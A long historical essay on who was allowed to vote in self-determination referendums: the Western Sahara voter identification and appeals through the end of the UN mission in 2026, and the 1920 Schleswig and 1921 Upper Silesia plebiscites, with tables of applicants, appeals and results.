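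Identification restarted in December 1997, and the compromise soon ran into trouble. The commission summoned and interviewed about 830 people from the contested groupings who were in the census or closely related to someone who was. The United Nations reported that on the same days, 3,927 people who had not been summoned appeared in Laayoune and 495 in the Tindouf area. Another 8,613 came to Laayoune over the following days. Polisario accused Morocco of sponsoring them.

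These numbers do not prove that it did, since people who wanted a vote had good reason to come and knew that the commission had to hear them. But two years earlier, applicants in Laayoune could reach the centre only in Moroccan vans, and more than 12,000 people are unlikely to have got there without at least the authorities' approval.

### Annan decides to hear them individually

By 3 September 1998 the commission had finished with all the other groupings. The parties still could not agree on these three, so Annan made the decision himself in October, asking the commission to hear any member who wished to come forward and to test each person against the five criteria. To save time, it would begin hearing appeals from everyone else while these interviews were going on.

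According to the United Nations' 1999 account, Annan reasoned that a registered applicant from any grouping who met at least one of the criteria had a right to be on the list, and that refusing to hear the contested groupings might exclude people who qualified. He relied on the 1991 instruction to consider Western Saharans whom the census had omitted, which favoured Morocco's view that these people should be heard. But a hearing did not guarantee applicants a vote, and they could not qualify merely because their subfraction counted as belonging to the territory.

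Polisario accepted the proposal within weeks. Morocco, which had submitted most of these applicants, resisted it for months. It argued that holding appeals and interviews at the same time would treat applicants unequally, and warned that publishing a provisional list would anger the public. This reversal may have happened because both sides had received the totals from the earlier interviews and could guess how strict the commission would be with people who had no papers.

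Morocco accepted in principle in March 1999, after long talks about the details. During those talks, its officials acknowledged the UN's argument that the appeal hearings must not repeat the identification exercise. The new timetable set the referendum for the end of July 2000.

### The two provisional lists

Interviews with the remaining applicants from the contested groupings began on 15 June 1999 and ended in December. According to the United Nations, the commission had seen 42,774 people by 30 November, 33,002 of them in southern Morocco and only 667 in the Algerian camps.

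The commission's first provisional list, published on 15 July 1999, covered everyone interviewed before that summer. The second list, for the remaining applicants from the contested groupings, went to the parties in January 2000. MINURSO reports the numbers interviewed and accepted, and the other figures are calculated from those.

| Provisional list | Interviewed | Accepted | Refused | Acceptance rate |
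|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 1999 | 147,249 | 84,251 | 62,998 | 57% |
| January 2000 | 51,220 | 2,130 | 49,090 | 4% |
| Both | 198,469 | 86,381 | 112,088 | 44% |

The 4% acceptance rate supports UN staff's doubts about many of the applicants from Morocco, and it suggests that the pressure they described did not determine the final decisions. It does not show that the other 96% were impostors, because a genuine Saharan with no documents and two sheikhs who disagreed would normally have failed too. The rate probably also understates the share of these groupings' members who qualified overall. The commission had already interviewed at least some of the strongest candidates, those in the census and their close relatives, and their results would have gone into the first list.

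Six months of individual interviews with these people added only 2,130 names, about 2.5% of the combined roll. Annan was still right to hold the interviews, because the commission could not have identified those 2,130 people without interviewing the rest.

The combined list was much closer to the electorate Polisario wanted than to the one Morocco had tried to register. It held 86,381 adults, against 73,497 people of all ages in the 1974 Spanish census. That is a modest increase, since almost everyone who had been a child in 1974 was now an adult, as were many people born since. The criteria Polisario had strongly opposed did not add enough voters to overwhelm those from the census, at least once the commission had tested the claims.

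But these lists were provisional. Morocco protested that the commission had removed several thousand people when it reviewed its interviewers' decisions. The United Nations explained that in this review the commission compared the decisions on members of the same family, took account of the parties' comments and could reverse an interviewer's decision to include or exclude someone. Annan assured Morocco that anyone removed without a valid reason could get redress on appeal.

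### More appeals than people refused

People had six weeks to appeal after each list. The first brought about 79,000 appeals and the second 54,889. The United Nations broke down the second round by the place where people filed them:

| Place of filing | All appeals | Share | Against exclusion | Against inclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 41,319 | 75.3% | 40,225 | 1,094 |
| Western Sahara | 12,922 | 23.5% | 12,650 | 272 |
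| Tindouf | 499 | 0.9% | 422 | 77 |
| Mauritania | 149 | 0.3% | 119 | 30 |
| All places, as printed | 54,889 | 100% | 53,327 | 1,562 |

The overall total is correct, but the entries in the last two columns add up to 53,416 and 1,473 rather than the printed sums, so someone probably counted 89 appeals in the wrong category.

Almost 99% of these appeals came from Morocco and the territory, at least partly because very few people in the camps had applied as members of these groupings. More strikingly, the United Nations found that almost everyone refused on the first list had appealed, which is hard to imagine in six weeks without someone organising it.

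The commission received more appeals than it had issued refusals. It had refused 62,998 people on the first list and received about 79,000 appeals. On the second list, it had refused 49,090 people and received 53,327 appeals against exclusion. Some people may have appealed twice, or without having been interviewed. Challenges to other people's inclusion cannot explain the surplus in the second round, because the United Nations counted them separately.

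The two rounds total 133,889, which the United Nations gave as "more than 130,000". Other accounts put the total near 131,000, about 2% lower. The 79,000 was a rounded number, and the commission was still processing those files in May 2000, so it may have removed some duplicates later, though this is a guess. The difference is too small to affect anything that follows.

Doubling the electoral roll would have required 86,381 successful appeals, or 65% of all those filed. If each successful appeal had to come from a different person whom the commission had interviewed and refused, the commission would have had to reverse its decisions on 77% of those people.

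In a close referendum, far fewer successful appeals could have changed the result. If everyone on the provisional roll had voted and independence had led by 55% to 45%, the margin would have been about 8,640 votes. If the voters added on appeal had all chosen integration, the result would have changed once about 8% of the refused applicants had won their appeals. Nobody knew the real split, but both parties could see that the appeals might decide the referendum.

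### Why the appeals threatened to repeat everything

Under the settlement plan, people who appealed had to present evidence of new facts or circumstances. This requirement was meant to keep appeals from becoming second interviews, but most of the first appeals only named witnesses who would supply the new facts at a hearing. The parties disagreed about whether naming witnesses was enough.

Polisario and Algeria wanted the commission to apply the rule strictly, which they said would eliminate many appeals. Morocco replied that every applicant had a right to appeal and that naming a witness with new information met the requirement. This revived the dispute about oral testimony, because if a new witness was enough, an applicant like Hamdi could bring a different old man to say where the applicant's father was born, and the commission would again have to decide whom to believe.

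Morocco's reading would have made the rule almost meaningless, and it was hard to reconcile with what its officials had acknowledged a few months earlier. But a strict reading could be unfair when testimony was often the only evidence, especially to applicants who did not know why they had failed. Human Rights Watch had warned in 1995 that withholding reasons, together with the vague standard of proof, could turn the appeals into "a virtual repetition of the entire identification process." If the United Nations had given each rejected applicant a reason, it could have asked appellants to address it and rejected appeals that did not.

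The hearings would have taken a long time even if the parties had been willing. The commission worked fastest from December 1997 to September 1998, when it interviewed nearly 10,000 people a month. At that rate, 133,889 hearings would take about fourteen months, and a hearing with witnesses would surely last longer than an interview of a few minutes. In December 1999 Annan told the Security Council that he saw little possibility of a referendum before 2002 "or even beyond".

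In early 2000 the commission's staff rehearsed hearings at four appeal centres. On 14 May Baker brought the parties together in London, but they still could not agree on how to proceed.

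## Western Sahara, 2000–2026: the list set aside and the mission ended

In a United Nations report eight days after the London meeting, Annan relayed Baker's assessment that the prospects for a referendum were "as distant as ever". Baker blamed nine years of "fundamental differences" over how to interpret the settlement plan. Annan noted that the plan had no mechanism for enforcing a result, and he wanted the parties to bring specific solutions to their next meeting or be ready to discuss other ways of ending the dispute.

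The UN had been considering alternatives since the 1980s. Theofilopoulou (2006), in *The United Nations and Western Sahara*, writes that Pérez de Cuéllar was trying to persuade King Hassan to prefer autonomy for the territory even while the two were discussing the settlement plan. Officials held the first real policy discussion soon after Annan took office in 1997, and turned at once to the option of putting the plan aside and seeking a "third solution". Theofilopoulou covered the territory at UN headquarters from 1994 to 2004 and assisted Baker, so she knew the discussions at first hand but also had a stake in how his work is judged. Annan could not openly abandon a plan that both parties said they wanted, so Baker first had to find out whether it could still work.

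During the talks of 2000, Morocco said it would not take part in a referendum that shut out any Sahrawi entitled to vote. In Berlin that September, its delegation claimed that the process would exclude two-thirds of the Sahrawis. The commission held some 244,000 identification files and had accepted about 86,000 people, or 35%. The Moroccan figure is therefore about right if every applicant was a Sahrawi with a claim to vote, which was the point in dispute.

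At the same meeting Morocco offered for the first time to discuss a settlement outside the plan, provided it respected Moroccan sovereignty. Polisario refused. According to Theofilopoulou, it was by then convinced it would win the referendum. Baker warned Morocco that unless it soon offered the territory some real self-government, MINURSO would start preparing the appeals. He had concluded that Morocco did not want the appeals heard, even though its applicants had filed nearly all the latest ones.

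In June 2001, Annan proposed putting the settlement plan on hold without formally abandoning it. His report, the United Nations' *Rapport du Secrétaire général sur la situation concernant le Sahara occidental* (2001), also proposed suspending the Identification Commission once it had stored its files safely. He admitted that the UN had perhaps been too optimistic and had persisted too long. He wrote that the referendum as designed left the loser with nothing, and he thought finishing the list would not have been enough. The refugees would still have had to return to a territory that Moroccan forces policed, and nobody had a way to make the loser comply.

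### Five electorates in two plans

The same report contained Baker's draft Framework Agreement. Under it, the people of Western Sahara would run their local affairs, including taxes, police and schools, while Morocco kept foreign policy, defence and the power to prevent secession. A referendum on the territory's final status would follow within five years, but the draft did not list the choices.

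In January 2003 Baker presented a more detailed Peace Plan with a similar division of powers. The UN would hold the referendum four to five years after the parties signed, and independence would be on the ballot. The United Nations' *Security Council Extends Western Sahara Mission Until 31 July* (2003) sets out who could vote under this plan. Between them, the two plans contained five different electorates:

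| Vote | People on the provisional voter list | People on the refugee repatriation list | Other adult residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 draft: first executive | Yes | No | No |
| 2001 draft: assembly | Not for that reason alone | Yes | If resident since 31 October 1998 |
| 2001 draft: referendum | Not for that reason alone | Not for that reason alone | If resident for the whole previous year |
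| 2003 plan: executive and assembly | Yes | Yes | No |
| 2003 plan: referendum | Yes | Yes | If resident since 30 December 1999 |

Under the 2001 draft, the provisional voter list would be used only to elect the first executive. Annan expected Polisario-backed candidates to win that election. But after four years the assembly would choose the executive, and long-settled Moroccans could vote for the assembly.

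To vote in the final referendum, people would have needed to live in the territory for the year before it, whether or not they were on the list. This rule would have admitted a Moroccan clerk who moved to Laayoune thirteen months before the vote and excluded a woman named in the Spanish census who was still in the Tindouf camps. Most of the refugees had told the UN that they would return only to the desert east of the sand wall, because they feared for their safety on the Moroccan side. The parties were to agree on the date in advance, so Morocco would also have known when to bring people in.

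Algeria objected to this in a memorandum to Baker. It complained that he had referred to the "population" of Western Sahara rather than the Sahrawi people, who alone held the right to self-determination. In its view, the one-year rule would erase the distinction the UN had spent years trying to draw between two peoples.

The 2003 plan gave a vote in the referendum to any adult who met one of three conditions. People on the provisional list kept their vote, and the plan disregarded the appeals. Refugees could also qualify through a list that UNHCR, the UN refugee agency, had drawn up for their return. By May 2000 the agency had pre-registered 119,698 people, starting from the provisional voter lists and adding immediate family. Because this list included children, it covered some people who had been too young for the voter lists but would be adults by the time of the delayed referendum. A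 child who was eleven in October 2000 would be old enough to vote by late 2007, about the earliest the referendum could have taken place if the parties had signed in 2003.

Everyone else needed to have lived in the territory continuously since 30 December 1999, whatever their ancestry. This admitted the Moroccan settlers, whom the 1991 criteria had excluded. Baker presented the plan three years after that date, so neither side could move people in to qualify. A settler could also prove recent residence much more easily than Hamdi could prove where his father was born. The UN would decide who qualified, and nobody could appeal.

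But only people on the two lists, the voters the UN had identified and the refugees' families, could elect the government that would run the territory before the referendum. Long-term residents, including settlers, would join them only in the referendum on the territory's status.

### Who accepted and who refused

Morocco accepted the 2001 draft as a basis for negotiation. Its UN representative said that the draft guaranteed Moroccan sovereignty, according to the Mail & Guardian's *Morocco Accepts UN Plan for W Sahara* (2001). Polisario's leader, Mohamed Abdelaziz, told Baker that any solution other than independence amounted to integration with Morocco. Theofilopoulou adds that Abdelaziz would not keep a copy of the draft.

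In February 2002 Annan and Baker asked the Security Council to choose among four options that would not need both parties' consent: carry out the settlement plan, impose a revised version of the 2001 draft, divide the territory, or close the mission. Polisario preferred the settlement plan and could accept division, while Morocco would accept only the revised draft, and reluctantly. The Council chose none of them and asked Baker for another plan that provided for self-determination.

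Polisario first responded to the 2003 plan by asking to return to the earlier one. It now wanted the commission to decide all 130,000 appeals without the sheikhs, and promised to accept the decisions as final. It also wanted the Council to enforce the result under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, which allows measures to be imposed without the parties' consent. Annan thought enforcement very unlikely, since the Council had just declined to impose any of the four courses. Algeria was more favourable to the new plan, and Polisario accepted it on 6 July 2003.

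Morocco objected mainly to having independence on the ballot. Annan replied that independence had also been one of the two choices in the settlement plan, which Morocco had accepted, and that the new electorate included long-term residents. To meet the objection, he and Baker proposed a third choice, which was to keep the self-government that the new plan set up. Morocco complained that this would divide the people who might otherwise vote for integration. That argument was weak because a choice needed more than half the votes to win, and if none got that, the top two would go to a run-off. Had self-government been eliminated, its supporters could have switched to integration, unless they preferred independence.

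The Council unanimously backed the plan in July 2003, but called it an "optimum political solution" on the basis of agreement between the parties (UN News, *Backing envoy's plan, Security Council extends UN mission in Western Sahara*, 2003). Theofilopoulou says diplomats added the ambiguous wording to win over one important member. The wording let Morocco argue that the plan needed its consent.

In December 2003 Morocco sent Baker a counterproposal for autonomy with no option of independence. He asked for changes and got two more versions, and in the last Morocco insisted on "autonomy within the framework of Moroccan sovereignty." In April 2004 the Council reaffirmed its support for Baker's plan but gave stronger support to a solution both sides could accept, even though Annan and Baker had told it that none existed. Baker resigned on 1 June, which Morocco's foreign minister called "a triumph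 of Moroccan diplomacy."

### The end of the mission

In 2007, Morocco made a new proposal for the territory to govern itself under Moroccan sovereignty. The proposal mentions administrative, judicial and economic powers but does not otherwise explain how the region would work, according to EFE's *La ONU renueva la misión del Sáhara Occidental* (2025). The Trump administration endorsed it in 2020, the same year the ceasefire collapsed.

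On 31 October 2025 the Security Council adopted resolution 2797, which renewed the mission for a year. It called for negotiations without preconditions on the basis of the Moroccan proposal, while still providing for self-determination. Eleven members voted for it and none against. Russia, China and Pakistan abstained, and Algeria, then a member, did not vote.

A year later the Council could not agree on another renewal. On 30 October 2026 it voted on two drafts (La Nouvelle Tribune, 2026). The United States' draft would have made the Moroccan plan the only basis for negotiations and removed the word "Referendum" from the mission's name. It got 11 votes, with China, Pakistan and Somalia abstaining, but Russia vetoed it. Russia's draft, which would have extended the existing mandate unchanged to 31 October 2027, got three of the nine votes it needed, with one against and 11 abstentions. The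 Council was no longer arguing about who would vote in a referendum.

The mandate expired at midnight on 31 October. The next day Secretary-General António Guterres said that the mission's departure "does not abrogate" the people's "inalienable right to self-determination", allAfrica reported. His personal envoy, Staffan de Mistura, would continue to look for a settlement. But Morocco's royal palace declared the UN political process "suspended" and said that the envoy's briefings to the Council were no longer necessary, according to the Kenyan broadcaster KBC (2026). The palace also promised to respect the ceasefire.

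The United Nations has listed Western Sahara as a non-self-governing territory since 1963, as Human Rights Watch (2026) noted in March. It remains on the list even though some governments recognize Moroccan sovereignty.

The last 30 UN military observers east of the sand wall left on 1 December 2026, and the mission aims to finish withdrawing by 31 January 2027, according to RTVE's *La ONU retira a sus últimos observadores del este del Sáhara Occidental* (2026). In November the US ambassador to the UN, Mike Waltz, visited Rabat, repeated his government's support for Moroccan sovereignty and called on Polisario to return to the ceasefire.

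The provisional voter list would now be too old to be of much use, even if both sides wanted a referendum. A person who was 18 when the interviews began in 1994 turned 50 in 2026.

### Did the dispute over voters stop the referendum?

The usual explanation for why the referendum never took place is that the two sides could not agree on who would be eligible to vote. AP's *UN's peacekeeping mission in Western Sahara enters liquidation phase after mandate expires* gave this reason in 2026, as did an official statement to the Irish parliament, the Oireachtas, in 2001. There is plenty to support it. Apart from the ceasefire, identifying voters was the only major part of the settlement plan that the UN ever began to carry out. Annan called it the most contentious issue and one of the main causes of the repeated deadlocks.

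Theofilopoulou thinks the real obstacle was that both parties were determined to win a vote that would give the winner everything. On her account, the UN kept offering technical fixes for the voter list when the parties' disagreement was political. Annan came close to this view in 2001, when he wrote that identification had become a zero-sum game because the referendum would produce one winner and one loser.

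The years of dispute over the list fit both explanations, because a party that cares only about winning will fight over a list that may decide the result just as hard as one that sincerely cares who belongs to the people. To distinguish the two motives, one would have to change the electorate while keeping independence on the ballot, and see whether the party that had objected to the voters then accepted the referendum. It would also help to know whether each party's willingness to hold the referendum rose and fell with its chances of winning.

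Each side's willingness to proceed rose and fell with its chances of winning. Theofilopoulou judges that until 1996 Polisario was the more obstructive, fearing that the UN would register most of Morocco's applicants, while Morocco was keen to get on with the interviews. They switched roles after seeing the partial results, as their responses to Annan's 1998 proposal showed, although neither had changed its mind about who was a Sahrawi. An internal UN analysis predicted that no more than a few thousand of the roughly 65,000 applicants from the contested groupings would qualify to vote.

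The 2003 plan comes closest to the test described above. Morocco had complained for a decade that the list was too narrow, yet it still refused when Baker offered an electorate that included the settlers. But Baker had changed other terms as well, so the comparison is imperfect. The referendum would have followed at least four years of government by an authority that settlers could not elect, and Morocco may have feared that Polisario would use those years to win people over. The plan also restored the vote to refugees in the camps, who would have lost it under the one-year residence rule of 2001. Morocco's counterproposals suggest that it was objecting to the option of independence rather than to these other terms, because their crucial change was to take that option off the ballot.

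This position was not new, since King Hassan had spoken of a referendum that would confirm Moroccan sovereignty when he accepted the idea in 1981. Even so, Morocco might have accepted a vote ten years before its 2003 refusal. It would probably have gone ahead if the UN had accepted most of its 180,000 applicants, and Polisario would then almost certainly have walked out. The makeup of the list in the 1990s therefore affected which party blocked the referendum, even if both were so ready to block it because of the stakes.

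The lack of enforcement is harder to interpret. Morocco had reason to fear losing a vote even if nobody was going to make it leave. It already held most of the territory but lacked international recognition of its rule, which a defeat would have put further out of reach. Polisario worried that Morocco would stay even if Polisario won. After East Timor voted for independence from Indonesia in 1999, Australia led the force that restored order there. Theofilopoulou reports that Polisario asked Spain, Belgium and Italy to be its "Australia", and that all three refused.

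Some of the officials in charge did not believe in the referendum either. Theofilopoulou writes that Boutros-Ghali told the Security Council in December 1995 that he had not expected the vote to take place. He had hoped the figures from a completed identification would lead the parties to negotiate. Jensen, who ran the commission, later wrote that he understood early on that he was not supposed to be too successful. Theofilopoulou found no sign that the UN had ever adopted this as policy, and people often claim foresight after a failure. But if the two men's accounts are accurate, the UN was not always trying its hardest to finish the list, and its failure to do so is weaker evidence about whether the eligibility dispute could have been solved.

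The dispute over voters is enough to explain why the UN missed its January 1992 date for the referendum, and it explains much of the delay over the next eight years. It cannot explain the collapse of the 2003 plan, which did not rely on sheikhs to identify voters and allowed no appeals. Morocco rejected that plan because the ballot included independence. This is good evidence that by then Morocco would not risk a vote on independence, even with the settlers taking part. It is less certain whether Polisario was willing to lose such a vote, because it accepted the plan only after Morocco had made its opposition clear.

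## Schleswig, 1920: natives, long-term residents and the expelled

The duchy of Schleswig lay at the base of the Jutland peninsula, between the kingdom of Denmark and the German lands. Denmark lost a war over it in 1864, and within a few years it belonged to Prussia. Most people in the north of the duchy still thought of themselves as Danes. Prussia's 1866 peace treaty with Austria provided for a vote on whether the northern districts should return to Denmark, but Prussia never held it, and the two powers cancelled the clause in 1878. Many Danish-minded people left under Prussian rule, and the German authorities expelled others, especially around 1900, when Ernst von Köller governed the province.

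Germany's defeat in 1918 reopened the question. In October, H. P. Hanssen, who represented the Danes of Schleswig in the German parliament, asked for a vote, and on 14 November the German foreign secretary promised in writing to let the peace conference settle the matter. Two days later the political association of the Schleswig Danes met in the town of Aabenraa and drew up terms for the vote, including a rule on who could take part. The Allies, rather than Denmark or Germany, made the final decision on that rule in Article 109 of the Treaty of Versailles, and they changed the Danish proposal considerably.

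### How the rule changed between Aabenraa and Versailles

Schultz Hansen (2020), in *Da grænsen blev trukket*, prints the Aabenraa resolution, and the US State Department's *Section XII.—Schleswig (Art. 109 to 114)* gives the treaty text with notes. Both gave the vote to women as well as men and set the voting age at about 20, but they differed on every other condition:

| Tie to the territory | Aabenraa resolution, November 1918 | Article 109, June 1919 |
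|---|---|---|
| Born there | Vote only if still living there | Vote wherever they live |
| Moved there | Vote after ten years' residence | Vote if resident since before 1 January 1900 |
| Expelled by the German authorities | Vote only if born there | Vote wherever they were born |

The treaty therefore admitted more people who lived elsewhere and fewer who had moved in.

The birth clause did the most to enlarge the roll. Christian Peter Beck, for example, was born in 1877 in Skodborg, a parish just south of the old border, and his family emigrated soon afterwards. He could have lived there for at most three years. By 1920 he was a senior clergyman in the far north of Jutland. He travelled back to vote and preached in Skodborg church on the morning of the poll. *Kom hjem og stem* (Larsen 2020), a local history of the vote in that parish, tells his story.

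The same clause gave a vote to a Prussian official's son born while his father was stationed in the area, even if the family moved to Berlin a year later. According to Larsen, the Danish government protested about such cases but could not get the rule changed. Fink (1978), in *Da Sønderjylland blev delt 1918-1920*, explains that the protest came too late because Danish politicians did not study the draft treaty closely enough when it appeared on 7 May 1919. They were so shocked by another provision, an extra voting zone in the south, that nobody noticed in time that natives living elsewhere now had a vote. Fink thinks the change greatly benefited the German side. Larsen points out that it also helped the Danes, since it covered people who had left before 1864 and the children of Danish servants who had worked in the area for a while.

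The expulsion clause was meant for people the German authorities had driven out, and it required no minimum length of residence. A Danish association called Sønderjyderne ("the South Jutlanders") told its readers that even a short residence was enough, and that many shop assistants and farmhands expelled under Köller would qualify. The association also assumed that the clause covered Danish citizens who had left because the Germans would not renew their residence permits. That was a generous reading, since the treaty mentions only expulsion.

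### The people who arrived after 1900

A German customs clerk who moved from Kiel to Aabenraa in 1901 and stayed had no vote in 1920, and neither did his wife if she had come with him. Any children born to them there were too young to vote. Under the Danes' 1918 proposal, both parents could have voted. The 1900 cutoff also excluded Danish farmhands who came south later, but most of the newcomers it excluded had probably come from Germany, since the territory had been German for half a century.

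The choice of 1900 as the residence cutoff is hard to explain. Slosson, in *Treaty with Germany. Part III, Section XII. Political Clauses*, traces the drafting through the minutes of the peace conference and reports long arguments about the zones, but gives no reason for the date. In practice, the cutoff treated newcomers much like natives. The treaty came into force on 10 January 1920, so the youngest natives with a vote had been born in the first days of 1900, and newcomers needed to have lived there for about as long as those natives had been alive. This may be a coincidence, because nobody in the spring of 1919 knew when the treaty would take effect. Larsen thinks the fairness of requiring twenty years' residence is open to question.

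According to the State Department's notes, the German delegation accepted a plebiscite but wanted a smaller voting area and wanted German officials to stay in their posts under a neutral commission. The Allies replied that Prussia had evaded the vote it promised in 1866. Germany's recorded objections did not concern who could vote. Larsen imagines pro-German speakers at local meetings complaining of unreasonable voting terms, but he worked from Danish newspapers and does not report an actual speech.

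The voters and the future citizens did not match, much as in Scotland in 2014. The customs clerk, who could not vote, automatically became a Danish citizen when the territory changed hands. Only people who had settled there after 1 October 1918 needed the Danish government's permission. The official's son in Berlin could vote, but remained German unless he asked to become Danish. But the treaty gave adults two years to choose the other nationality. The clerk could choose German nationality and keep his house in Aabenraa, but he would have to move to Germany within a year.

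### One zone voted as a block, the other by commune

The treaty divided the voting area into zones. The northern zone ran from the old border to a line just north of Flensburg, the largest city in Schleswig, and a majority across the whole zone would decide its future. The middle zone, which included Flensburg, would vote some weeks later, with a separate result for each commune, the smallest unit of local government.

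The Danes proposed this arrangement and had worked out its effect. In a paper of 9 November 1918, Hanssen recommended fixing the southern line first and letting everyone north of it vote as one unit. He knew that some places inside the line had German majorities, but thought Denmark could absorb all the Germans there. He warned that including Flensburg in the block would shrink the Danish majority and might eliminate it. Some of the Danes at Aabenraa disagreed. Two members from the Flensburg area signed the resolution with the reservation that their city belonged to North Schleswig and that the neighbouring districts should vote on the same day.

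In Paris the British foreign secretary, Arthur Balfour, doubted that counting by commune was wise. The French delegate André Tardieu answered that the Danes themselves had asked for it. He said they were sure of winning the north but feared that the middle zone would go to Germany if it voted as a unit, even though many of its communes might choose Denmark. Slosson also records Tardieu saying that holding the southern votes later was supposed to encourage Danish supporters, who would already know how their northern neighbours had voted.

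The draft treaty had added a third zone farther south, reaching roughly to the old Danish frontier rampart, the Dannevirke. A private Danish movement wanted the border there whatever the inhabitants thought, and French diplomats supported it because they hoped to weaken Germany. The Danish government did not want the land. *The reunification of Denmark in 1920*, published by nordics.info, explains that the government expected many Germans to vote for Denmark only because Germany was so poor after the war. Niels Neergaard, the leader of the Danish Liberals, told his party that a vote in this zone would be a disaster, and reckoned that Denmark might end up with eleven or twelve German members of parliament. On 14 June 1919 the Allied leaders dropped the zone because of Denmark's objections, so its inhabitants did not get a vote.

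Grænseforeningen, a Danish association concerned with the border region, gives the results in Grænseforeningen's *Folkeafstemningen 1920* (2020). The percentages and the bottom row are calculated from them:

| Zone | Date in 1920 | For Denmark | For Germany | Danish share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern, counted as one block | 10 February | 75,431 | 25,329 | 74.9% |
| Middle, counted by commune | 14 March | 12,800 | 51,724 | 19.8% |
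| Both added together | | 88,231 | 77,053 | 53.4% |

Turnout was about 90% in both zones. Denmark won none of the middle-zone communes that bordered the northern zone, and it got about a quarter of the vote in Flensburg.

Hanssen had feared that Denmark might lose the north if Flensburg voted together with it. But if the same votes had been counted as a single block, Denmark would have won the whole area, including Flensburg, by 11,178 votes. The border could then have moved well to the south, even though four in five voters in the middle zone wanted to stay in Germany.

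Counting the northern zone by commune would have helped Germany instead. Tønder, Højer, Aabenraa and Sønderborg had German majorities, but the block vote took them into Denmark with the countryside around them. Aabenraa and Sønderborg were surrounded by Danish-voting parishes, so leaving them in Germany would have been awkward. But Tønder lies a few kilometres north of the present border, and a count by commune might well have kept it in Germany.

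The International Commission that ran the vote recommended the line between the zones as the border, and Denmark took over the northern zone that summer. The fiercest dispute after the vote was among Danes, over Flensburg. King Christian X wanted Denmark to take territory in the middle zone, and he dismissed the elected government, which insisted on respecting the result. Others proposed international rule for the middle zone, but the British quickly rejected this. These critics wanted to set the vote aside, but they did not claim that the wrong people had voted.

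### Twenty-five days to make a roll

The commission's detailed rules appeared in the newspapers on 16 January 1920, and the northern zone voted on 10 February. In those 25 days officials had to draw up a roll of more than 100,000 people, many of whom lived in another country. In Western Sahara, identifying the voters for a roll of similar size took more than five years.

German troops and senior officials had to leave within ten days of the treaty taking effect. The commission then governed the area, with British and French soldiers to keep order. The Allies chose three of its members, and Norway and Sweden chose one each. In her 1933 study of the post-war votes, Sarah Wambaugh called a plebiscite without thorough international control beforehand "a crime against the inhabitants", according to Spaces of Internationalism's *Plebiscites since the World War*. In Western Sahara, by contrast,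 Moroccan police stood outside the identification centres.

The commission left most of the work of compiling the electoral roll to local people. In each rural commune, a committee decided who qualified, drew up the list and displayed it publicly so that people could complain. District commissions met daily to supervise the committees. Residents voted where they had been living on 1 January 1919, natives from elsewhere voted in their birthplace, and expelled people voted in the commune they had been expelled from.

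A native living elsewhere had to apply in writing and enclose proof. A woman born in Skodborg who had moved to Copenhagen, for example, could post a form to Sønderjyderne, which would send it to the committee in Skodborg. If the committee accepted her, it signed an identity card bearing her number on the roll. She then attached a photograph, which a local official in Denmark certified as hers. The card served as her passport at the border and let her into the polling station. Applicants usually had to prove where and when they were born, and the region kept written records of births, so the committees did not need old men to testify about an applicant's father.

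These committees were not neutral. Peter Schøning, who chaired the one in Skodborg, spoke at a Danish campaign meeting that January and urged people to display so much red and white that Germans arriving to vote would wish they had stayed away. But his committee also included German-minded men, and it had less room for judgement when checking an applicant's birthplace than it would have had when assessing a disputed family history.

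Around Aabenraa, somebody got hold of the lists of Danes due to travel and sent those people official-looking cards saying that they were not on the roll. On polling day, voters put a printed slip marked for Denmark or Germany into an envelope. Newspapers later reported that some Danish supporters had received envelopes with a slip already inside, and adding a second would have made the vote invalid. Larsen repeats these reports as a weakness in the procedure but does not say how many votes were affected.

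### The journey home

Both sides worked hard to bring their supporters back. Denmark offered free travel to the polling place and home again, gave state employees paid leave and refunded the photograph for those who could not afford it. The Danish railways ran nineteen special trains. On 7 February four ships left Copenhagen with 1,250 passengers, some over 90 and some carried aboard on stretchers. According to one account, a few of the oldest passengers died from the strain after voting. Since food was scarce in Schleswig, the organisers asked travellers to bring a parcel for their hosts.

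Prisoners of war came back too. Morten Schultz of Skodborg, who had fought in the German army and been captured by the French, sailed from Rouen on 4 February, reached his parents' farm at about midnight on 8 February and voted on the 10th. Up to 2,500 Danish-minded men who had deserted from the German army could also vote if they met one of the treaty's conditions.

According to Grænseforeningen, about 15,000 people travelled to the northern zone from the north and about 9,000 from the south. Together they cast nearly a quarter of the votes there. In Skodborg, visitors made up as many as 40% of the roughly 1,100 voters.

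Nobody knows how the visitors voted, because their envelopes went into the same boxes as everyone else's. The direction they came from is a reasonable guide, though some families had surely ended up in the country they liked less. If every visitor from the north chose Denmark and every visitor from the south chose Germany, the residents voted for Denmark by 60,431 to 16,329, a share of 78.7%. The visitors would then have reduced Denmark's share by nearly four percentage points but increased its lead by 6,000 votes.

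This partly supports Fink's view that the birth rule helped Germany. Visitors from the south would have supplied more than a third of the German vote, and visitors from the north only a fifth of the Danish vote. But more visitors came to vote for Denmark than for Germany, and some of those voting for Denmark, the expelled natives, could also have voted under the Aabenraa rule.

The visitors could not have changed the result in the northern zone. If all 24,000 had chosen Denmark, residents would still have preferred it by 51,431 to 25,329. It is also implausible that visitors decided the middle zone. Germany led there by 38,924 votes, so visitors choosing Germany would have had to make up at least 60% of all voters to account for that lead. In Flensburg, they would have had to make up at least half.

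Visitors may have decided the result in individual towns. Germany won Aabenraa and Sønderborg with only about 55% of the vote, and a few hundred visitors could account for a lead of that size. The northern zone's votes were counted as a block, so the town results did not affect the border. But if the two zones had voted as a single block, Denmark's lead would have been less than half the number of visitors to the northern zone alone, and both governments would have had good reason to check every identity card.

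### Upper Silesia, 1921

Schleswig held the first plebiscite under the Treaty of Versailles. Andrew Bonar Law told the House of Commons in April that no other had yet taken place (Hansard, 1920). *Plebiscites and Postwar Legitimacy* notes that roughly two million people voted in five border regions in all, and that the most contested was Upper Silesia, an industrial region that both Germany and Poland claimed.

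In Upper Silesia too, the treaty gave a vote to natives wherever they lived. Tens of thousands had moved west to find work in German cities, and about 190,000 non-residents came to vote on 20 March 1921, nearly all of them from Germany. Polish leaders had objected that people who had left for good should not decide the future of those who had stayed. The Allies considered making the visitors vote on a separate day, but in the end let everyone vote together.

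Germany won by about 707,000 votes to 479,000. The visitors cast about 16% of the vote, a smaller share than in northern Schleswig, but their votes had more effect because nearly all of them came from one side and the result was much closer. If every one of them chose Germany, the residents preferred it by only about 517,000 to 479,000, and the birth rule accounted for most of Germany's lead.

The treaty required the Allies to consider the result in each commune, so the overall majority did not settle the border. Germany claimed the whole region because it had won that majority, and Poland claimed the communes where it had won, along with much of the industrial district around them. Polish insurgents rose in May to prevent a settlement they expected to favour Germany. In October the Council of the League of Nations recommended dividing the region, and the Allies did so.

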